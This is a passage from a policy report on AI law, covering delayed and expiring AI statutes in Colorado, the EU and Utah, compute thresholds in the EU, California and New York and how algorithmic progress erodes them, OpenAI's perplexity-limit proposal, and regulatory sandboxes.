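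In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who decided whether to change the rule. Crash investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, for instance, do not work for the agency that certifies aircraft. By the time of the survey, the board had issued more than 10,000 recommendations, and the responsible authorities had adopted over 80% of them. McCray and colleagues observed that agencies had rarely chosen these arrangements themselves and that Congress or another outside body had usually imposed them.

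Reviews also depended on funding. Experts updated human nutrition standards about every five years until core funding ended, after which they could do so only when enough sponsors came together.

### Colorado's law that never started

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI in high-stakes decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Senate Bill 24-205 required developers and users of these systems to take care to prevent discrimination. Firms using them also had to assess the systems' impact and run a risk management programme. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations. Its main duties were to start on 1 February 2026, which gave legislators about 20 months to improve it.

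After failing to agree on how to amend the act in 2025, Colorado's legislators moved its start to 30 June 2026. The law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) describes the legal challenge that followed. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the act was unconstitutional, and the federal Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April a judge approved an agreement that the state would not enforce the act until the court had ruled on xAI's request to block it.

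Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, four days later. The two chambers passed it by final votes of 34 to 1 and 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law repealed the duty to prevent discrimination, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. EPIC, a privacy group, regrets the loss of these safeguards in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) and adds that many industries are exempt from what remains.

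The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mainly requires that people be told about AI's role in decisions that affect them. If an AI system materially influences a decision to refuse someone a loan, the lender must explain the system's role within 30 days. The applicant can ask how to correct wrong personal data and can ask for a person to reconsider the decision, where commercially reasonable. These duties apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, eleven months after the original start date.

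The drafters sensibly let the attorney general's power to write rules take effect as soon as the governor signed, while firms' duties start later. But the rules are also due by 1 January 2027, so firms could receive the final version with almost no time to prepare. Dickinson and Frazier, who generally want legislators to wait, would have a law take effect only once its regulator has shown it can do the job. By that standard, Colorado's preparations look thin. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 and assumed the new work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

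The start date soon drew lobbyists. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or failing that a grace period or a staged start. The department had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding. EPIC and two other consumer groups pressed for stronger rules in the same consultation. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, confirmed that the start date was still 1 January as of 20 November.

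The industry seems to have won by waiting the law out, since legislators dropped the duty at the centre of the act under threat from a federal lawsuit. It seems less accurate to say that the delay worked as intended, though Colorado did replace a law with serious critics before it imposed any costs. In two years, the delay produced useful complaints about the drafting but no measurements, so legislators learned almost nothing about how often AI systems discriminate against people in Colorado.

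### Europe moves its deadlines

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules were set to apply in stages. Its bans on the most harmful uses and its duties for general-purpose models applied first. The rules for "high-risk" systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, education and policing, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

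Those rules rely on technical standards that tell a firm how to comply, and the standards were late. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in November, the high-risk rules would apply after a transition period once the Commission had confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or by a fixed final date if that came sooner. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

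The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, dropped the condition and kept the latest dates. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, delays of 16 and 12 months. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the legislators separated the law from a larger package to pass it in time. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first set of high-risk rules would have applied.

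Fixed dates are easier for firms to plan around, and they stop the Commission from delaying the rules by never declaring the standards ready. But if the standards are late again in December 2027, the EU will still have to choose between enforcing rules that firms don't know how to follow and postponing them again.

Postponing a law's start date can also permanently reduce what it covers. A firm that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change. The postponement therefore gives firms another 16 months to put hiring or credit systems on the market under that exemption.

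The omnibus also added protection. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, as well as general systems whose makers take no reasonable steps to prevent this. The regulation's preamble connects the bans to a clause in the AI Act that tells the Commission to keep the list of banned practices under review. They may not be a success for mandatory review, though, because the Commission's proposal did not include them. The Parliament and the member states added them to a bill that they needed to pass quickly for another reason.

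### Utah's repeal date

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire on 1 May 2025. Among other things, it required businesses to tell customers who asked that they were dealing with generative AI, and it set up the state's testing programme for AI firms. In March 2025 the legislature extended the act to 1 July 2027. In the same session it passed another bill that narrowed the disclosure duty, so that most businesses have to disclose their use of generative AI only if a customer asks clearly and directly. Licensed professionals have to volunteer the information only in high-risk conversations, such as those involving medical or financial advice.

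The expiry date may have prompted the narrowing, but Utah's legislature meets every year and could have amended the law anyway. Because the law was originally set to last only one year, legislators voted on the extension about ten months after it took effect. That was enough time to hear that a duty is awkward for businesses, but too little to find out whether customers benefit from it. The new expiry date allows for two more annual sessions before the law ends.

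### A temporary bar on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on states enforcing most laws that regulate AI. Supporters argued that firms could not cope with fifty sets of rules and that Congress needed time to write a national one. According to EPIC, forty state attorneys general opposed the ban, including Colorado's, although Governor Polis supported it. Senators tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money and then by cutting it to five years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December the president ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court instead, and the government's intervention against Colorado followed.

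A bar like this is preemption with a sunset clause, since the states get their powers back after ten years if nobody acts. It is less cautious than it sounds, because Congress would have had no duty to pass a national law or study anything in the meantime. The bar would also have removed one source of evidence, since states could not have tried different rules and compared the results.

Temporary bans can also become permanent. In 1998 Congress banned states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, while the industry was young. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016, when the industry no longer needed the protection. If a ban on state AI laws expired after two years unless Congress passed a national standard, supporters of federal rules would have a stronger reason to write one.

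### Waiting, lobbying and missed deadlines

Firms may ignore a law that is about to expire. Suppose a compliance system costs £1 million, and a firm expects to pay £300,000 a year in fines without one. If the law lasts ten years, the fines come to £3 million, so the firm buys the system. If the law lasts two years, they come to £600,000, and the firm will buy the system only if it thinks the legislature is more than two-thirds likely to renew the law for another two years.

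A legislature can reduce this problem by making the law last longer than the investment takes to pay off, and by keeping firms liable after expiry for what they did while the law applied. It can also use short-lived laws mainly for duties that cost little to set up, such as reporting serious incidents. Postponed start dates are harder to defend. A firm that prepared early for Colorado's 2024 act spent money on impact assessments that the state never required, and next time it will probably wait. Legislatures can partly address this by starting the simple duties on time and delaying only those that depend on missing standards, as the EU largely did.

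A renewal vote also gives lobbyists a date to work towards, and politicians can withhold renewal of a useful law to win something unrelated. In 2017 a group of conservative Texas legislators delayed a bill to continue five agencies until it missed a deadline. The agencies included the board that licenses doctors, which hardly anyone wanted to abolish. The lieutenant governor held back a replacement bill to force a special session on other matters, including a bill restricting which toilets transgender people could use. The legislature renewed the agencies that summer, and the toilet bill failed.

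Lobbyists work on permanent laws too, usually with less publicity. Colorado's consultation drew consumer groups as well as businesses, partly because everyone knew the date. An independent evaluation published some months before the vote helps the side with less money by giving it findings it could not have paid for. Legislators can also spread expiry dates over several years and vote on each renewal separately, so there is less to bargain with.

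Mandatory reviews have the opposite weakness, because people can easily ignore them. Dickinson and Frazier warn that a badly designed review becomes "mere bureaucratic pageantry", and the six unconfirmed review cycles in McCray and colleagues' survey suggest that many reviews never take place. The air quality programme avoided both outcomes because an outside committee checked the science and citizens could sue when the agency was late. An AI law could copy both features, specify the data reviewers will need and require firms to collect it from the first day. It could also require ministers to respond publicly to each recommendation. Reviews should be more frequent than the five-year cycle Congress chose for air pollution, since an AI time horizon that doubles every seven months would double eight times between reviews. The EU's yearly review of its banned AI practices is closer to the right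 interval.

The most serious objection is that a law may expire just when people need it. A 2015 American law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with the government and each other. It lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 because its renewal was attached to a funding bill that Congress failed to pass, not because anyone had concluded that the protection was unnecessary.

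A law may also expire before its effects are measurable. In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons and large magazines for ten years but exempted those already made. In a 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department, Christopher Koper concluded that it was too early to assess the ban definitively, largely because so many exempt magazines were still in circulation. Congress let the ban lapse that September. The EU's exemption for AI systems already on the market could likewise make the AI Act's effects hard to measure in its first evaluations.

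Legislators can guard against accidental expiry by extending a law automatically for six months if the evaluation is late or the legislature has not voted. They can also have a basic law take effect when a detailed one expires. If a law requiring independent tests of AI models expired, for example, developers might still have to report serious incidents. An automatic extension weakens the pressure to decide, so the law should allow only one.

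### Choosing the default

The earlier two-period example can show when expiry is the better default. The rule costs 10 per period. The product is harmful with probability p, and if it is, the rule prevents a harm of 30. Suppose the rule is in force in period one, everyone then learns whether the product is harmful, and the legislature manages to act on that knowledge with probability r.

With a sunset clause, the possible mistake is that a needed rule lapses. Society then suffers 30 in harm and saves 10, for a net loss of 20. Without a sunset clause, the possible mistake is that a needless rule survives, at a cost of 10. Expiry has the lower expected cost when:

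20p(1 − r) < 10(1 − p)(1 − r)

The term (1 − r) cancels, leaving p < 1/3, the same threshold used to decide whether to adopt a repealable rule. For an extreme harm the threshold is close to zero, so continuing the rule is almost always the safer default.

The legislature may be more likely to renew a needed rule than to repeal a needless one, because an approaching expiry date puts renewal on the agenda, while a needless rule can go unnoticed for decades. If it would renew a needed rule 90% of the time but repeal a needless one only 20% of the time, expiry is the better default whenever p is below 80%. If it would renew a needed rule only 20% of the time but repeal a needless one 90% of the time, expiry is better only when p is below about 6%.

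So it matters a great deal who would ask for renewal. Texas agencies have staff and clients who will fight for them, and the FBI had the executive branch's support. But a job applicant whom a biased screening system would have rejected usually doesn't know that a rule protected her, so she won't campaign to keep it. That makes expiry a much riskier default for rules like hers.

Expiry dates suit AI rules where the main fear is over-regulation or lost experimentation, such as detailed paperwork duties, licensing requirements that may keep small firms out, and bans on state laws. Rules on security, incident reporting and safety testing for the most capable models are better kept in force, with a mandatory review, because the possible harm is large and might appear in the first month after a rule lapsed.

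A legislature can also make a lenient provision expire. Before suing a firm that has broken Colorado's 2026 act, the attorney general must normally give it 60 days to correct the violation, if a correction is possible. This requirement ends on 1 January 2030, so the law becomes stricter unless the legislature acts. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year on how many firms received the 60 days and how many failed to use them. The reporting duty is in the same subsection as the 60-day requirement, so both end together. Legislators will get two reports, in 2028 and 2029, and after that the act will not require any report on its enforcement.

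## Thresholds in AI law and who may change them

Legislators can also leave a law in force and change only the number that determines whom it covers. Laws on the most capable AI models usually contain such a number, the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Computation is easy to count, but the same amount produces a more capable model every year, so a threshold starts to go out of date as soon as legislators choose it.

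### Why laws count computation

The developer of a very capable model may have to test it for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. A hospital that trains a small model to sort its post should not have to do any of this, so the law needs a threshold that separates the two. Ideally the threshold would depend on what a model can do, but a developer learns that only after training, and it needs to know its duties earlier, while it can still plan the tests.

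A developer can work out the computation before it starts:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

Training on 50,000 chips that each carry out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second reaches 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in about 58 days. Both the developer and a cloud company that rents out the chips can do this calculation.

Computation was also a reasonable guide to capability when governments began to use it. For years, developers had improved their models mostly by training bigger ones on more data. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model of early 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators continued to use the 10²⁶ threshold.

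### The rules in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.

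The act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it outdated. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a rule it writes with authority from the Parliament and the member states. Either can block the rule within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Commission's authority lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the member states object.

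California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. According to the National Law Review, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases such a model. The most demanding duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

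Only the legislature can change these definitions. The state's Department of Technology must review them every year and recommend updates. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* sets the first deadline at 1 January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with the annual report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

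New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That version added a test of $100 million in computing costs and covered cheaper models that a developer had trained on the outputs of a model above the threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. The threshold is in the act itself, so legislators would normally have to pass a bill to change it.

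| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Size test for the heaviest duties | None | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Who can move the threshold | Commission, unless the Parliament or member states object | Legislature, with yearly advice from a department | Legislature |

Illinois has since passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

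### How the line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, then:

computation needed after t years = computation needed today ÷ gᵗ

time for a tenfold fall = ln 10 ÷ ln g

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

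Other estimates of yearly algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several near the low end, including a factor of about 3 from Gundlach and colleagues and a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a factor of several, possibly ten or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a factor of 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025.

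| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 times | 25 months |
| Amodei | 4 times | 20 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 15 months |
| MIRI, low | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, high | 60 times | 7 months |

MIRI's figure is higher partly because it tracks how quickly developers catch up with a level that the best models have already reached, and includes improvements made after a model's main training. Catching up matters a great deal for a law about dangerous abilities, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous if another model could already do so. But all these figures are averages over general performance, and the resources needed for a particular ability, such as finding software flaws, may fall faster or more slowly.

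California's timetable is slow by any of these estimates. The first recommendations are due 15 months after Newsom signed the law, and at Ho and colleagues' rate, the computation needed for a given capability will have fallen about ninefold by then. If the legislature acts on them in 2027, the change will normally take effect in January 2028. By then, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when Newsom signed the law would take about 1.8 × 10²⁴, less than a fifth of even the EU's threshold.

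Some strong models already fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this was true of most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically guessed too high. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that, according to an Anthropic employee, the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. This matters legally because SB 53 also counts that stage.

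A reply to the same post points out that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more. If any did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's SB 53, but it must file a report only for the models above the 10²⁶ threshold. It could have released some of the year's most capable models without a report. A rival that matched those models but never crossed the threshold would have no duties under the law.

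### Too many models and too few

Critics of compute thresholds have mostly worried about the opposite error, that the thresholds will cover too many models. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that computation is a reliable guide to harm. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that, as chips improve and investment grows, more models could exceed the threshold than the law was designed to cover. In a few years a medium-sized firm might use 10²⁶ operations to train an ordinary customer service model.

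The same argument has reached Congress. A bill drafted by Anthropic would set the federal threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's figures suggest that most of Anthropic's recent models are less than ten times above it, so the threshold is closer to current models than Sacks implied. His concern about start-ups is reasonable, but a revenue test like California's would address much of it.

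In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but imposes much lighter duties.

A single compute threshold can cover a low-risk model and miss a dangerous one. Suppose a low-risk model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and a dangerous one took 4 × 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁶ would cover only the low-risk model. Lowering it to 10²⁵ would cover the dangerous model but also bring in more low-risk ones, and raising it to 10²⁷ would exempt both.

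Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the law. If legislators fear a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as developers need less compute to produce that ability. If they want to watch the newest models because nobody yet knows what those can do, it should rise with the largest training runs. The AI Act doesn't quite settle which way its threshold should move. It gives two reasons for amending it: better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it, and more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it because ordinary developers can then reach it.

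### Capability tests and company size

SB 53 gives the California Department of Technology criteria for a good definition, which the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces. The criteria favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Computation does well on all of them, which is probably why it is still used despite so much criticism.

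Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but a developer can't test a model before training it, and every small developer would have to run the tests just to learn whether the law covered it. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, also warned that capability evaluations were not on track for the role policymakers expected them to play. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Tests therefore work better as a second step, after a computation threshold has narrowed the field to a few developers who can afford them.

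Revenue is simple and easy to check, but it measures the company, not the model. A start-up with billions from investors and no customers has no revenue, so it would escape California's heaviest duties whatever it built. A supermarket chain with a harmless shopping assistant would exceed a revenue threshold. Spending on computation is a better sign of a developer's ambitions, although a spending limit also becomes outdated as falling chip prices let developers buy more computation for the same money. These tests are most useful for exempting small firms from expensive duties after another measure has identified which models to regulate.

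### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that improves with the algorithms. Before reinforcement learning, a developer trains a language model to predict the next fragment of a text, called a token. If the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

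perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, those are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone for monitoring would be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written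 reasoning.

Pachocki proposed a commitment among companies to slow down, but a legislature could use the same measure to decide which models a law covers. The measure would avoid the drift described above, because a better algorithm lowers the loss even if the developer uses no more computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that supports publishing the figures, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

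Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. Mowshowitz draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's own chart, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4 would have missed nearly all the progress in between, including models that reason at length before answering. Kaplan also argues that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

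The scores are also hard to compare because each company tests its models on its own private code and divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If the first splits it into 120 tokens and the second into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, so the second looks much closer to a limit.

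A regulator could solve this problem by running every model on a text it keeps secret and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Secrecy would also make cheating harder, because a developer that holds its own test can train on similar material. But no such arrangement exists. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

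Even an accurate perplexity score would not show which dangers a model poses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Officials would do better to use perplexity as a warning that a model is unusual than as the sole basis for deciding the developer's duties.

### Who should be able to change the number

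A threshold in a statute is predictable. A company planning a training run for next spring can read the number today and know that it won't change unless the legislature votes in public to change it. Courts are also less likely to strike down a number that elected legislators chose than one that an agency chose under a vague power.

Relying on legislators to revise thresholds causes delay. At a sixfold yearly improvement, the computation needed would fall 56-fold in the 27 months between SB 53's signing and January 2028. If an agency could complete a revision in nine months, the computation needed would fall less than fourfold in that time. Oregon's mileage charge has a similar flaw, since its rate still assumes a car that gets 20 miles to the gallon, but fuel economy changes slowly enough for legislators to catch up.

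An agency that can change a threshold can decide who pays for compliance, so companies will lobby it. A large developer might want a high threshold that exempts its smaller models, or a low one that burdens its rivals. Legislatures face the same pressure, as Google's successful lobbying in Nevada showed, but they have to vote in public. An agency may also rely on developers for its evidence, as California's motor vehicle department relied on Cruise.

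Agencies that change a threshold can expect lawsuits from developers, who might argue that the agency exceeded its powers or ignored evidence. In the EU, a delegated act can change only the non-essential parts of a law, but the AI Act explicitly lets the Commission amend the threshold, so a claim that it exceeded its powers would be weak. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that federal judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress would therefore have to state plainly that an agency may change the threshold, and by how much.

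California's definition may soon matter more. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies and argues that early choices, including which companies to cover, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. In November the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the standards use the same definition, a strong model below the threshold would be exempt from them as well as from SB 53's reporting requirements.

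A legislature can combine the two approaches by setting an upper and a lower limit, such as 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ operations, and letting an agency move the threshold between them. The agency would have to publish its evidence for any change, and the legislature could block the change within a fixed period. Companies could plan for the lower limit as the worst case, and a captured agency could do only limited damage.

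### Writing a trigger for the line

The agency also needs a rule for when to act. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) argues that regulation tied to training scale alone is incomplete, partly because models can now improve by reasoning for longer after training. It recommends "if-then" triggers that tighten controls automatically, but does not test them or say what the numerical thresholds should be.

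Suppose a law is meant to cover any model as capable as the strongest one on the market when the law passes. The law names that model as the reference and sets the threshold at 10²⁶. The signpost is the least computation any developer has since used to match the reference. A public testing body would estimate it every six months. Because outsiders' estimates have been unreliable, developers would have to confidentially report how much computation they used for every model above 10²⁴.

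The trigger is the point at which the signpost falls below half the line. The agency must then lower the line within three months, unless the legislature blocks the change. The new line has to hold until the next one can replace it, which is nine months after the estimate:

new line = signpost ÷ g^(9/12)

If the testing body found that a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations matched the reference, the agency would have to act, because that is less than half of 10²⁶. The new threshold would be about 10²⁵ if g is 6, which gives a divisor of 3.8, but about 1.8 × 10²⁵ if g is 3, so the agency should use the latest estimate of g.

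Using a reference model instead of a reference score helps when existing tests stop being useful, because the testing body can run the old model on any new test and compare the results. This works only if the law requires the developer to keep a working copy. The body can also watch for signs that g is about to rise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies allocate their computing power. A jump in AI's share of the research could trigger an earlier review.

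As the threshold falls, it will cover more of the less capable models. Raising it again would exclude dangerous models, so the agency should exempt individual models that fall well short of the reference. It should also be able to add a model that is below the threshold but matches the reference. The EU's AI Act already provides for both powers in some form.

The threshold can't keep falling for long. If it reached 10²⁵ operations in 2027, it would reach 10²⁴ about 15 months later, and a thousand of the chips in the earlier example can do that much computation in a month. More firms and universities could then train such a model than a regulator could keep track of. The law should therefore treat 10²⁴ as the point where this method stops working for a fixed danger, and the government should have other protections ready by then, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA and faster repair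 of software flaws.

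## Sandboxes for testing AI under supervision

A regulatory sandbox, where a firm tries out its product under supervision, is one way for a small firm to find out what "human oversight" should mean for software that ranks job applicants. A compute threshold can determine whether a law covers a developer's model, but it can't settle that kind of question. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox in 2016 for financial technology. By February 2025, researchers had found more than 60 related to AI, data and technology, according to the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*.

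### How a sandbox works

Suppose a start-up has built software that ranks job applicants and doesn't know whether it complies with the law. It applies to the sandbox, explaining what is new about the product, which rule causes the difficulty and how it will protect the people involved. The regulator then chooses which applicants to admit. In the first two rounds of its own sandbox, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 41 of them went on to test.

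Next, the start-up and the regulator agree on a written plan. It might cover three employers and 2,000 applicants over six months, with a recruiter reading every application that the software rejects. The plan should also set conditions for ending the test early, such as the software shortlisting women at less than four-fifths of the rate for men.

The FCA could give a firm a limited licence, explain how it interprets a rule, waive one of its own rules, or promise not to punish conduct that the plan allows. It could not waive an act of Parliament. An interpretation can help every firm with the same question, while a waiver helps only the firm that receives it.

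During the test, the firm reports results and problems, and the regulator can change the safeguards or stop the test. At the end, the firm launches the product under the ordinary rules, changes it or drops it. The regulator writes up what it learned and, if the rule was the problem, clarifies or changes it for everyone. With a staged permit, the regulator judges whether an operator is ready for the next stage, but a sandbox can also show whether the rule itself makes sense.

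### The EU's sandboxes

The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. When negotiators agreed in May to postpone it, only one of the 27 states had a sandbox operating, according to *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* in The Regulatory Review. The final text of the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026) moves the deadline to 2 August 2027.

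These sandboxes relax only a few rules. A firm that follows the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined for violations during the test, but it remains liable for any damage it causes to others. Under certain conditions, it can also reuse personal data collected for another purpose to develop AI that serves the public interest. Otherwise the sandbox mostly offers supervised help with compliance. On its page *AI regulatory sandboxes*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur describes officials and firms working through new and complex legal questions before a product goes on sale.

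A firm leaves the sandbox with an exit report and, if it asks, written proof of what it has done there. *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* (ai-act-law.eu) requires bodies that later check the product to take these documents "positively into account". That could mean faster approval, which is probably the main reason to join.

The new dates weaken the arrangement. Most high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027, only four months after the sandbox deadline. If a state opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a firm that immediately starts a six-month test will finish in February 2028, after the rules have begun to apply.

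The Commission must also write common rules on who may join, how tests run and how they end. It published a draft in December 2025 and took comments until 13 January 2026. The draft admits only systems not yet on the market. Small firms would take part for free, but authorities could recover their costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The rules were not yet final in April, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warned that some national authorities might have far fewer resources than others and that developers might choose the least strict sandbox. Ahern's *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) foresees trouble with building capacity, coordinating authorities and attracting firms.

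The omnibus also allows the EU's AI Office to run its own sandbox, but does not require it to. This sandbox would cover AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It would exclude medical devices, border control and several other uses. Small firms get priority, but few train their own general-purpose models. If the start-up with the hiring software used another company's model, it would normally have to go to a national sandbox.

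Firms can also test some high-risk systems on real users without joining a sandbox. The national authority must approve the test plan, but if it doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. The omnibus extended this route to AI in more kinds of product, and states may now set up similar schemes for AI in products such as cars and aircraft. Some firms will probably prefer this route, which gives officials less contact with the product.

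On 4 December 2026 the EU member states agreed on a recommendation for sandboxes in all fields, not only AI. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that member states should set clear terms for entry, liability and exit, stop tests that fail or could cause harm, and evaluate the results. The recommendation is not binding, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's original proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

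### Utah, Texas, Washington and Britain

American programmes offer firms more relief from the rules, and usually for longer.

| Programme | What it can relax | Longest test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU national sandboxes | Fines, for firms that follow guidance | Set in each plan | Due by 2 August 2027 |
| Utah | Penalties and some state rules | Two years | Running since 2024 |
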